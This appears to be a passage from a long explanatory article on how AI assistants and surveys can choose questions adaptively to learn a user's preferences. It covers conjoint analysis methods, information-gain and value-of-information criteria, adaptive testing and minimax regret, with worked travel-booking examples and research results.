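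Sauré and Vielma replace the sharp-edged region with a multivariate normal distribution, an oval cloud of probability that is densest at the centre. Each answer shifts and narrows the cloud without ruling out any part of it. The system applies Bayes' rule with the same formula for response error as the Bradley–Terry model, then approximates the result with a new normal distribution to keep the next update simple.

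This *ellipsoidal method* also shows how to weigh the two principles of the polyhedral method when the available options don't allow a perfect cut. Sauré and Vielma prove that the expected size of the cloud after an answer depends only on the expected difference in utility between the options and on how much that difference varies across the possible users. The expected difference should be near zero, and the variation should be large. The program searches for the question with the best combination of the two, which took less than 0.3 seconds on average.

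In a simulation with 12 features and two options per question, the ellipsoidal method predicted 75% of new choices correctly after eight questions for people who differed a lot and often made errors. The original polyhedral method needed 16 questions to reach 76%, and the probabilistic version needed 16 to reach 77%, although all three used the same Bayesian estimate at the end. But the ellipsoidal method has to start with a prior. When the simulated population differed from that prior, the method still did better than the polyhedral methods, except in short surveys where the final analysis could use everyone's answers to correct the prior. In those surveys, the polyhedral questions did slightly better. Sauré and Vielma did not test their method on people.

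None of these repairs helps when the weighted sum itself is the wrong model of how a user chooses. Sawtooth Software, the company behind ACA, is now convinced that most people in complex surveys apply cut-offs, such as a maximum price, instead of adding up advantages. A user who cares a lot about emissions but never pays more than $250 would always choose the $100 coach over the $260 train. The polyhedral method would put this user's emissions weight at 0.70 or less, and repeating the question would only reinforce the error.

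Some newer methods relax the weighted-sum assumption in other ways. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) allows utility functions of any shape, and *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses choices between lotteries to learn people's attitudes to risk.

### Do adaptive questions bias the estimates?

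Random errors normally cancel out over many answers, but Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that they may not when earlier answers determine later questions. Statisticians call the resulting distortion *endogeneity bias*. Hauser and Toubia criticized ACA's rule of comparing products with nearly equal estimated utility because it makes all partworths look too large, and small ones proportionally more so. A company could then spend money on features that customers hardly care about.

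The bias appears even with two features. Suppose a user would pay $60 extra for a faster trip and $40 extra for a cleaner one. The assistant first asks how much more the faster trip is worth than the cleaner one. The right answer is $20, but the user's answer is $30 too high half the time and $30 too low the other half. The assistant then asks how much more the improvement that seems less valued is worth than an ordinary trip, because those two options are closer in value. This time the user answers correctly.

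| First answer | Second answer | Estimate for faster | Estimate for cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster is worth $50 more | Cleaner is worth $40 | $90 | $40 |
| Cleaner is worth $10 more | Faster is worth $60 | $60 | $70 |
| Average | | $75 | $55 |

Both averages are $15 too high, which is 25% of the faster trip's true value and 38% of the cleaner trip's. The first error always inflates the estimate for whichever improvement then looks more valuable, and the second question is never about that improvement. If the assistant had asked about the cleaner trip in both cases, its estimate for the faster trip would have been $90 or $30, which average to the correct $60.

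Liu and colleagues (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that the problem disappears if the analysis follows the *likelihood principle*. Under this principle, all the information the data contain about the weights is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers for each possible set of weights. The assistant chose each question based on answers it already had, so the choice adds no evidence about the user. A Bayesian system can therefore use the same likelihood formula whether it chose its questions adaptively or drew them at random.

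Both sides can be right, because they ask different questions. Hauser and Toubia fix one person's true weights and average the estimates over many imagined surveys. Liu and colleagues start from the answers to one survey and ask which weights they support. A Bayesian assistant with an accurate prior and error model would be right on average across its users, although its estimates for a particular kind of user could still be off. Liu and colleagues' reply also requires the analysis to include every answer that influenced the choice of questions. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia did this in the wine survey by using people's initial ratings both to choose the questions and to estimate the partworths. Sauré and Vielma report that Hauser and Toubia found no apparent bias in choice-based polyhedral questions, so the original criticism applies less to them.

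### Asking about importance directly

An assistant could also ask people how important each feature is, but people who rate features one at a time tend to call all of them important. In Netzer and Srinivasan's *adaptive self-explication*, people divide 100 points between two improvements, so giving more to one means giving less to the other. The travel assistant could ask a user to divide the points between cutting the price from $300 to $100 and cutting the travel time from ten hours to two. A user with weights of 0.5 for cost and 0.3 for time should give about 62 points to the price and 38 to the time. Two perfectly accurate answers would reveal all three weights, while it takes seven yes/no answers to find them to the nearest 0.1.

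With many features, the method saves questions by not comparing every pair. People first rate the levels of each feature and rank the features by importance. They then compare the first, middle and last features in the ranking, two at a time, by dividing points between them. The program estimates the importance of the other features by drawing a straight line between those it has measured. To find the gap where these estimates could be furthest off, it multiplies the difference in importance between the features at either end of each gap by the number of features in between, and picks the largest result. Two more questions compare the feature in the middle of that gap with those at either end.

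In a study of digital cameras, for example, one participant gave resolution an importance of 21.4, battery life 8.5 and video clips 0.7. Four features lay between resolution and battery life, and five lay between battery life and video clips. Multiplying the difference in importance across each gap by the number of features in it gives about 52 for the first gap and 39 for the second, so the program next asked about price, which was in the middle of the first gap.

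Netzer and Srinivasan randomly assigned 154 people to adaptive self-explication, adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) or the graded polyhedral method. Before the survey, participants ranked four cameras in each of two sets. The cameras had 12 features. Adaptive self-explication predicted their favourite in each set 61% of the time, compared with 40% for ACA and 44% for the polyhedral method. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

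The people in the other two groups had also rated the importance of each feature, and these ratings alone predicted 45% of favourites. Their 21 adaptive comparisons of partly described cameras therefore added nothing measurable. This casts doubt on how much choosing comparisons cleverly can help when products have many features, although the study did not test plain choices or the later repairs. Participants also ranked hypothetical cameras rather than buying real ones.

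About half the advantage of adaptive self-explication came from ranking the features and half from dividing points. A second study, with 193 people and laptops with 14 features, found that the method also predicted choices better than a fixed set of point-division questions. But the people who answered the fixed questions had not ranked the features first, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from adapting the questions.

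In the camera study, five point-division questions predicted favourites as accurately as the full set, which averaged 18 questions. But respondents answered those five only after rating all the levels and ranking all 12 features. Netzer and Srinivasan estimate that even with seven point-division questions, the whole survey would have taken nearly 13 minutes.

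## How does a Bayesian method choose the most informative question?

The polyhedral method relies on geometry to find a good question. A Bayesian method instead calculates how many bits each question should provide on average, and asks the one that provides the most. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, and statisticians now call it *expected information gain*. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe how to use it adaptively, in a loop:

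1. Start with a prior over what the user might value.
2. Calculate the expected information gain of every candidate question.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, treat the posterior as the new prior, and return to step 2.

### Scoring the candidates

For a question q, the score is

EIG(q) = H(answer to q) − average over possible users of H(answer to q | user)

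Here H is entropy. The first term measures how unsure the system is about which answer it will get. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew exactly what the user valued. This remaining uncertainty comes only from response error. The difference between the two terms is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the user's values.

Suppose the travel assistant believes a new user is cost-led with probability 0.5, time-led with probability 0.3 and emissions-led with probability 0.2. It can ask three questions, each of which distinguishes one type from the other two. Users of every type pick the trip that doesn't match their type 10% of the time.

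| Question | Chance of picking the first trip | Uncertainty about the answer | Part due to response error | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trip, or a faster and cleaner one? | 50% | 1.000 bits | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Fast trip, or a cheaper and cleaner one? | 34% | 0.925 bits | 0.469 | 0.456 |
| Clean trip, or a cheaper and faster one? | 26% | 0.827 bits | 0.469 | 0.358 |

The 34% in the second row, for example, combines time-led users who answer correctly (0.3 × 0.9) and other users who answer wrongly (0.7 × 0.1). The assistant asks the first question because it has the highest score.

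If the user turns down the cheap trip, the probabilities become 0.10 for cost-led, 0.54 for time-led and 0.36 for emissions-led. The entropy falls only from 1.49 bits to 1.34, because the assistant still can't tell the time-led and emissions-led types apart. If the user picks the cheap trip, the probability of cost-led rises to 0.90 and the entropy falls to 0.57 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so the average fall is 0.531 bits, as shown in the table.

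After the user rejects the cheap trip, the assistant scores the questions again. The question about the fast trip now scores highest, at 0.53 bits, compared with 0.49 for the clean trip and 0.21 for repeating the first question. If the user picks the fast trip, the probability that the user is time-led rises to 91%.

The assistant could also have scored each question by computing the posterior after every possible answer. But with 1,000 candidate questions and two answers to each, that would take 2,000 updates, while the formula above uses only the current probabilities. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) introduced this shortcut for models so flexible that the entropy of their parameters is hard even to define.

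Expected information gain is easy to calculate for closed questions because the system can go through all the possible answers. For open questions, it cannot list every sentence a user might write, so it has to simulate replies and estimate how likely each one is. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the standard way of doing this converges slowly. Eight times as much computation typically reduces the mean squared error by a factor of only four. Even so, *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain to choose which questions a language model asks about a user's preferences.

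### Hard-to-predict answers can be worthless

*Uncertainty sampling* is a simpler rule that uses only the first term of the formula and selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict. It would rank the three questions in the table in the same order as the full formula, because response error is the same for all of them.

Uncertainty sampling, which picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, fails when some answers are noisier than others. Suppose the assistant could also ask the user to choose between two identical trains that leave five minutes apart, and no type of user cares which one they take. The answer is a coin flip, so it has one full bit of uncertainty, but all of that is response error and the expected information gain is zero. After the user has turned down the cheap trip, the answer about the fast trip has only 0.997 bits of uncertainty, so an assistant using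 uncertainty sampling would ask about the two trains instead. The reply would not change its beliefs about the user, so it would keep asking the same question indefinitely.

Adaptive Conjoint Analysis comes close to this rule because it picks near-ties, which are the hardest choices to predict. The ellipsoidal method avoids the problem because it also picks questions that possible users would answer differently.

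Houlsby and colleagues use the name *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD, for expected information gain applied to the parameters of a model, such as the travel assistant's weights. The name comes from another way to read the formula, in which a question scores well if the possible users would each answer it confidently but disagree with one another.

"Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning" compared BALD with eight other ways of choosing examples for a person to label. Uncertainty sampling did badly on an artificial dataset with a cluster of noisy examples, but matched BALD on many real datasets, probably because those contained little noise. On average, every other method needed more labels than BALD to get close to the best achievable accuracy. The closest method typically needed only one or two more, but it took much more computing time and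 used the test cases in advance.

The same paper extends BALD to pairwise preferences, using a flexible utility function instead of a weighted sum. The researchers built their preference tests from ordinary numerical datasets, so the results don't show how well the method works with human answers. They also found that BALD sometimes chose poor questions at the start, when the model had little data, and suggested picking the first few at random. An assistant that can ask only five questions would then have few left to choose with BALD.

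### Fisher information and adaptive tests

Nursing and medical licensing exams already choose questions adaptively, and so do many health questionnaires. In *computerised adaptive testing*, a program measures a single trait θ, such as medical knowledge or the severity of a depression, on a scale where the population has a standard deviation of 1. It draws on a bank of questions that many people have already answered, so it knows how likely each answer is at each level of the trait. After every answer it re-estimates the person's level and asks the question with the most *Fisher information* at that level. *Development and Validation of an Item Bank for Depression Screening* gives the formula:

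I(θ) = sum over possible answers k of P′ₖ(θ)² / Pₖ(θ)

Pₖ is the probability of answer k, and P′ₖ is how fast that probability changes as the trait changes. A question therefore has high Fisher information if a small difference in the trait would noticeably change the answers. The standard error (SE) of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions so far. Tests commonly stop when the SE falls to about 0.30. *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Schizotypal Personality Disorder* gives the formula reliability = 1 − SE², so an SE of 0.30 corresponds to a reliability of 0.91.

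In the earlier example with only cost and time, if β is 10 and the true time weight is 0.5, the offer to save eight hours for $200 has a Fisher information of 100 about the time weight. The offer to save two hours for $50 has only 6.25. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about four answers to the larger offer or 64 to the smaller one.

The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the true weight is 0.5. Fisher information depends on the number the assistant is trying to find, so the program has to use its current best guess. If the user's time weight is really 0.9, the $200 question has a Fisher information of only 0.13, because such a user would almost always pay. Expected information gain averages over all the weights that are still possible instead of relying on one guess. Rainforth and colleagues add that with several unknowns, Fisher information is a table of numbers,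 and the choice of summary can change which question looks best.

Adaptive tests can be very short when they measure a single trait. In *Validation of two PROMIS item banks for measuring social participation*, Terwee, Crins and colleagues (2018) had 1,002 Dutch adults answer every question in two banks, one about their ability to take part in social activities and one about their satisfaction with those activities. They then used the answers to simulate a test in which a program chose the questions. The table shows the average number of questions asked and the share of people whose score had a reliability of at least 0.90.

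| Method | Ability to take part | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| All the questions | 35 questions, 92% | 44 questions, 97% |
| Fixed short form | 8 questions, 85% | 8 questions, 95% |
| Adaptive, always 8 questions | 8 questions, 82% | 8 questions, 93% |
| Adaptive, stopping at an error of 0.30 or after 12 questions | 4.7 questions, 86% | 4.3 questions, 94% |

At the same length, the adaptive test was no better than a well-designed fixed form. It saved questions by stopping once its estimate for each person was precise enough. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, found a clearer benefit from choosing the questions, but their comparison was with random selection, a weaker baseline. In their simulation of a medical exam with 2,815 questions, a test that stopped at a reliability of 0.90 needed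 58 questions on average when they were chosen by Fisher information and 89 when chosen at random. Choosing by Fisher information saved about a third of the questions, but most of the reduction from 2,815 came from stopping early.

Later gains in precision take more questions here too. In *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Separation Anxiety Disorder Among Adolescents*, reaching a standard error of 0.5 took about 7 of the 68 questions, reaching 0.4 took 11, and reaching 0.3 took 17.

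Four or five questions can be enough for a health questionnaire, but they may not be enough for an assistant to learn someone's values. The Dutch questionnaires each measured one trait, using questions that were all about nearly the same thing and had five possible answers. The travel assistant has to learn three weights, and often gets only a yes or no to each question.

### Information that matters later

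Like the standard method that Ellis and colleagues improved on, BALD can waste questions on weights that hardly affect any choice. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose a different target, *expected predictive information gain*. It measures how much the answer to a question q should reduce uncertainty about the answers to the questions that will come up later:

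EPIG(q) = average over later questions q* of [H(answer to q*) − average H(answer to q* | answer to q)]

Suppose the travel assistant's user only ever travels on a route with an expensive flight and a slower coach that is cheaper and cleaner. The assistant then needs to know whether the user is time-led, and gains nothing from telling cost-led and emissions-led users apart. With the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores are:

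| Question | Information about the type of user | Information about later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap trip, or a faster and cleaner one? | 0.531 bits | 0.124 bits |
| Fast trip, or a cheaper and cleaner one? | 0.456 bits | 0.262 bits |
| Clean trip, or a cheaper and faster one? | 0.358 bits | 0.026 bits |

The best first question is now the one about the fast trip, which provides more than twice as much useful information as the one about the cheap trip.

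Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example in which the information about a model's parameters grows without limit while the information about the predictions of interest shrinks to zero. In practice, BALD tends to choose strange cases because the model is most uncertain about them. When the researchers used it to pick 50 examples from a pool of 100,000, it did much worse than random selection, and the larger the pool, the worse it did. The predictive score did well on the same task.

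Bickford Smith and colleagues also trained a program to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using a pool of images that contained all ten digits. The predictive score beat BALD by a wide margin, because BALD used some of its questions on digits that didn't matter. The advantage was smaller when the pool contained only relevant images. They note that parameters and predictions are usually tightly linked in linear models, such as the travel assistant's weighted sum. Which score the assistant uses therefore matters most when the user's later choices involve only some of the features, as on the route with the flight and the coach.

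The predictive score requires the system to have some idea of what it will be asked to predict. In the digit experiments, the score still did well when the researchers drew the "later" cases from the unfiltered pool, so a rough idea was enough. The score also takes more computation than BALD. *When, Where, How* (2026) calculates it from the predictions of a pretrained model for tables of data. The method adds each possible answer to the data in turn and measures how the model's other predictions change, without retraining the model.

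Even this score measures bits of information rather than how much the assistant's decisions improve. An answer can make the assistant much surer of a prediction without changing which trip it books.

### Testing the method on people

Economists have run the largest of these tests with real respondents. For *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (2018), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues built a system called DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation) to measure how people feel about risks, losses and delays. Each question about risk offers a choice between a sure amount of money and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. DOSE assumes that a gain of x dollars is worth x^ρ to the person and a loss of x dollars is worth −λx^ρ, and has to estimate both ρ and λ. Someone is *loss averse* if λ is above 1, because a loss then hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and *loss tolerant*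 if λ is below 1.

DOSE picks each question by expected information gain. It models response error with the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model, but it doesn't fix β, which measures a person's consistency, in advance. It treats β as a third unknown and estimates it for each person from the same answers.

The researchers first replayed data from 120 laboratory participants who had each answered 140 such questions. They treated the estimates from all 140 answers as the truth. After 20 questions that DOSE had chosen, the estimates were off by 12% on average, compared with 21–22% after 20 questions in random order. Matching DOSE's accuracy took about 50 questions in random order.

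They then simulated 10,000 people and compared DOSE with two standard methods. In a *price list*, a person sees one lottery beside a column of rising guaranteed amounts and says at which amount they would stop choosing the lottery. In a *lottery menu*, a person picks their favourite of six lotteries. The table shows the average error as a share of the true value.

| Method | Loss aversion | Risk aversion |
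|---|---|---|
| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 15% |
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 21% |
| Price lists | 36% | 37% |
| Lottery menu | – | 35% |

In a simulation with 20 questions, DOSE was more than twice as accurate as the price lists. But the simulated people made choices and mistakes exactly as DOSE assumes, which gave it an advantage. When DOSE chose questions using the wrong utility function, its ranking of people by risk aversion became only slightly less accurate, and its ranking by loss aversion hardly changed.

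In 2015, a survey firm used DOSE to question a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who could win real money. Each person answered ten questions about risk and losses and ten about waiting for money. Including instructions, the first ten questions took a median of 115 seconds, while the first price list took 259 seconds.

Nobody knows these people's true preferences, so the evidence of accuracy is indirect. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability were less risk averse according to DOSE (a correlation of −0.21), but the price lists showed almost no relationship (−0.04). The price lists did show the relationship among people whom DOSE had rated as more consistent, which suggests that careless or confused answers had hidden it in the full group. When most of the participants repeated the survey about six months later, their new DOSE scores for loss aversion, risk aversion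 and patience had correlations of 0.38 to 0.45 with their first scores, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 for other measures of risk aversion. DOSE scores were more stable, but an assistant that relied on one from six months earlier would still often be wrong.

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) added a survey of another 1,000 Americans, who answered both a 20-question and a 10-question version. Across all the surveys, which covered 3,000 people, DOSE classified 47–57% as loss tolerant, compared with 16–32% of students. This was surprising because earlier research had concluded that most people are loss averse.

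The result doesn't depend on the model behind DOSE. In the survey of 1,000 people, 60% accepted a lottery with equal chances of winning $10 and losing $12 when they could have risked nothing. Only 28% of students accepted it. Economists had predicted about 30% for both groups.

Adaptive questions helped reveal this difference because DOSE offered increasingly bad bets to anyone who kept accepting them. An earlier study of the general population used 56 fixed lotteries, none of which lost money on average, so it could not have identified people who were strongly loss tolerant. A fixed survey could have found them, but only if its designers had thought to include bets that lose money on average.

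### What the system must get right

The system scores each question using its prior, its assumed error rate and its model of how people choose, so the score is only as good as those assumptions.

A poor prior is the easiest of these to correct. In the travel example, with a 10% error rate, an answer is nine times as likely to come from a user it fits as from one it doesn't. If the prior makes the odds of a user's true type ten times too low, about one extra well-chosen answer makes up for it. With a 25% error rate, it takes about two. But if the prior gives a type zero probability, no number of answers can raise it.

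With so few questions, though, even one or two extra answers matter. DOSE started from a prior in which the average person was clearly loss averse, with a λ of 2.3. Among the same 1,000 Americans, the 10-question version classified 47% as loss tolerant and the 20-question version 57%. The two versions also included different kinds of lottery, but Chapman and colleagues think the gap is consistent with the prior's influence, since people whose λ is just below 1 need to answer more questions before their estimates fall that far from 2.3.

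Assuming the wrong error rate makes the system overconfident or underconfident. The travel assistant was 91% confident that its user was time-led after two answers. If people err 25% of the time, the right figure is 71%. The first question would have been the same in either case, so the harm comes from stopping too early or choosing later questions based on the wrong probability. DOSE reduces this risk by estimating each person's consistency, but ten answers provide little information about it. People's consistency scores correlated at only 0.22 between the two surveys.

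The method also requires errors to be honest mistakes. Someone who knows that their answers determine later questions could answer falsely to get better offers. Chapman and colleagues cite an experiment in which even sophisticated participants didn't do this after researchers told them it was possible. A shopper who suspects that an assistant is trying to learn how much they would pay has a stronger reason to do so than those participants had.

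The model of how users choose is the hardest of the three to check using the method's own results. DOSE's designers reanalysed their data with other utility functions and still classified 46–53% of the 2015 sample as loss tolerant. But Rainforth and colleagues warn that when nobody can build an accurate model, a simple rule of thumb may choose better questions than expected information gain does. Suppose the travel assistant's user cares most about comfort, which isn't among its three types. If the faster trips in its questions are also more comfortable, after two answers the assistant will assign a 91% probability to the user being time-led. Its entropy will fall from 1.49 bits to 0.49, and it will book the fastest flight even if the seats are cramped.

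## When is another question not worth asking?

The travel assistant can stop asking once no answer would change what it books. Suppose only two trips are on sale, a coach ($100, 8 hours, 90 kg of carbon) and a fast train ($200, 4 hours, 20 kg), and the three types of user have these weights:

| Type | Weights (cost, time, emissions) | Utility of coach | Utility of fast train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-led | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.880 | 0.565 |
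| Time-led | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.740 |
| Emissions-led | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.565 | 0.845 |

In the earlier example, a user who had turned down a cheap trip was probably time-led (54%) or emissions-led (36%), and the question with the highest expected information gain mostly separated these two types. But both types prefer the train, so the assistant would book it whatever the answer.

### Bits and better decisions

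*Value of information*, a measure that decision theorists developed in the 1960s, gives such a question a score of zero. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for AI assistants as

VoI(q) = average over answers of (expected utility of the best option after the answer) − expected utility of the best option now

With the original probabilities (0.5 cost-led, 0.3 time-led, 0.2 emissions-led), the train has an expected utility of 0.674 and the coach 0.660, so the assistant would book the train. If it asks about the cheap trip and the user takes it, the chance that the user is cost-led rises to 90%, and the coach's expected utility is then 0.249 higher than the train's. If the user declines, the train is still the better booking. The two answers are equally likely, so asking the question raises expected utility by half of 0.249, or about 0.125.

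| Question | Information gain at the start | Value at the start | Information gain after the user declines the cheap trip | Value after the user declines the cheap trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trip, or a faster and cleaner one? | 0.53 bits | 0.125 | 0.21 bits | 0 |
| Fast trip, or a cheaper and cleaner one? | 0.46 bits | 0.080 | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Clean trip, or a cheaper and faster one? | 0.36 bits | 0.032 | 0.49 bits | 0 |

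After one answer, no single further question is worth anything, although the entropy is still 1.34 bits. An assistant that kept asking until the entropy fell below half a bit would ask at least one more question and still book the same train.

Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's value to account for the user's effort. The assistant asks the question with the highest remainder and acts as soon as no remainder is positive. The penalty has to be on the same scale as the utilities. A penalty of 0.05 means that, for a cost-led user, one question is as bad as paying $12.50 more for the trip. At that level, the assistant would ask about the cheap trip and then stop. At 0.13, it would ask nothing.

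A question is also worth more when the stakes are higher, even though its information gain stays the same. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which a language model scored 1 point for naming the right animal and 10 for diagnosing the right disease. With the same penalty per question, it was worth asking more questions about the disease.

Their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, across tasks that included the guessing game, flight booking and online shopping. The alternatives either asked a fixed number of questions or stopped once the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. In the guessing game, the best fixed number of questions fell from 15 with a penalty of 0.01 per question to five at 0.05 and zero at 0.20, the highest penalty. The new method still asked questions at 0.20 and ended with a negative score. It may have overestimated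 the value of the answers because it relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares value of information with information gain. The assistant had to answer ambiguous factual questions and could first ask what the user meant. Versions that used information gain or an entropy threshold were about as accurate as the version that used value of information, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

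Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their assistant on cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model that other researchers trained specifically for these tasks satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. All the users in these experiments were simulated.

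In all these experiments, the researchers set the penalty for asking a question themselves, and the number of questions the AI asks depends heavily on that choice. The right penalty may even change from hour to hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks for the same person, where a question about one task uses up attention that another task may need more.

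### Three questions instead of hundreds

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied value of information to the much harder decision of whether a pregnant woman should have a prenatal test. Two tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, could detect Down's syndrome and similar conditions, but both raised the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling was more accurate and could be done earlier, but it was riskier. After the result, the woman could decide whether to end the pregnancy. A miscarriage or a termination might make a later pregnancy less likely.

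An outcome in this problem combines five features: the test, the condition of the fetus, whether and how the pregnancy was lost, what the woman knew, and whether she later had another pregnancy. These features can combine in 108 ways, more than 70 of which are realistic. Doctors had often avoided the problem by using one set of utilities for everyone, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. But the best choice depended considerably on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

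The usual way to measure the utility of an outcome is the *standard gamble*. The best possible outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. An interviewer asks whether the woman would rather have the outcome for certain or take a gamble with, say, an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. If she prefers the certain outcome, its utility to her is above 0.8. The interviewer adjusts the percentage until her answer changes, then moves on to the next outcome. At five questions per outcome, 70 outcomes would take 350 questions.

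Chajewska and colleagues asked the same kind of yes/no question but did not try to pin down any of the utilities. Their program starts from a prior fitted to other women's utilities and repeats four steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility. A strategy says which test to have, if any, and what to do after each result.
2. Estimate the *expected loss* from recommending it now. The program draws many possible sets of utilities from its current probabilities, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much worse the recommended one would be.
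3. If the expected loss is below a chosen threshold, stop and recommend the strategy.
4. Otherwise, ask the gamble with the highest value of information, update the probabilities, and start again.

In the travel example, once the user has declined the cheap trip, booking the train is a mistake only if they are cost-led, in which case they lose 0.315. There is a 10% chance of this, so the expected loss is about 0.03. Further questions, however many, could gain at most that much on average. If the burden of answering one question outweighs that gain, the assistant should certainly stop.

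The program could ask about any percentage for any outcome. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, for each outcome, the most valuable percentage to ask about is always one at which two strategies tie, so the program only has to compare a short list of gambles. It often moves to a different outcome after a single answer.

They tested the program with the utilities of 51 pregnant women whom other researchers had interviewed for an earlier study. They fitted the prior to four-fifths of the women, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every woman had been in a test group once. The ranges below cover mothers of different ages, and losses are on the scale from 0 to 1.

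| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A handful of questions was usually enough for a decision with more than 70 outcomes, because most utilities hardly affected which strategy was best. The program tended to overestimate the remaining loss, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than to stop too soon.

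The questions were also fairly easy to answer. The percentage in the first question was 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent, and in the third it was still 0.13 away. The standard gamble, by contrast, closes in on the point of indifference, where people make the most mistakes.

These numbers are still optimistic. The program took its answers from the recorded utilities and treated each one as certain, so errors in people's answers would raise the number of questions. The threshold also limits only the average loss, so an individual can lose much more. One woman lost 0.28 under the looser setting, at least seven times the average.

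### Looking several questions ahead

Chajewska and colleagues' fourth step calculates a question's value as if the program will act right after the next answer, which can make the program stop asking too early. In the travel example, after the user has declined the cheap trip, no single answer can change the booking, but two answers can. If the assistant asked about cheap trips again and the user chose the cheap one twice in a row, the coach would become the better booking. The plan "ask again, and once more if the user picks the cheap trip" is worth 0.022 and takes 1.18 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each question reduces the value by less than about 0.019.

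Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, therefore treats the whole conversation as one decision problem. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a model of a sequence of actions by a system that cannot see the true state of the world. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The system can either ask a question, which costs something and brings a possibly wrong answer, or make a final decision, which ends the process. Leaving out a discount for delay, the value V of a set of beliefs is the larger of two numbers:

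- the expected utility of the best decision now
- the highest value, over all questions, of (average V after the answer − cost of the question)

Since V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of every question that might follow it.

Boutilier gives an example in which this makes a large difference. Six risky outcomes form a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones (a utility of about 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05 each). Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user likes. For each pair, the system has a decision that leads to one of the two outcomes at random. It also has a safe decision with a utility of about 0.75.

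Suppose the system asks whether the user likes outcome 6, and the user says yes. Two pairs remain, and the better of the risky decisions has an expected utility of (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725, still less than the safe decision's 0.75. If the user says no, the risky decisions have even lower expected utility. No single answer changes the decision, so a system that looks one step ahead asks nothing and chooses the safe decision. With error-free answers, two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the utility to 0.95, minus a total penalty of only about 0.05 at Boutilier's rate of 0.02 per question.

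Looking ahead takes far more computation, which Boutilier's program did in advance. This took more than three hours on a computer of the time, even with only four outcomes, but the program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. It had to approximate V, and the errors sometimes made it repeat questions or ask nonsensical ones. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues described 24 years later still looks only one question ahead, which they list as a limitation.

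### Deciding without a prior

A system can also decide when to stop without assuming any probabilities. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier describe a system that tracks only which utility functions fit the user's answers so far. The *regret* of an option is how much less utility it gives the user than their best option would. Its *maximum regret* is its largest regret under any of those functions. The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, and stops asking when that number is low enough.

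The original choice between a flight ($140, 4 hours, 180 kg) and a slow train ($200, 8 hours, 20 kg) shows how this works. The difference in utility between them is

U(flight) − U(train) = 0.3 × w_cost + 0.5 × w_time − 0.8 × w_emissions

Before the assistant asks any questions, the flight could be worse than the train by up to 0.8, if the user cares only about emissions. The train could be worse by up to 0.5, if the user cares only about time. The assistant would therefore pick the train, which has a maximum regret of 0.5.

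The assistant now asks whether the user would rather save four hours or 100 kg of carbon, each of which is half of its scale. If the user chooses the carbon, their emissions weight is at least as large as their time weight, and the train's maximum regret falls to 0.3. The assistant then asks whether they would rather save $100 or 100 kg of carbon. If the user chooses the carbon again, the maximum regret falls to zero. The train is now at least as good as the flight for every set of weights that is still possible, although a third of the original triangle of weights remains. With only two trips, asking which one the user wants would be quicker, but the same calculation works for long lists.

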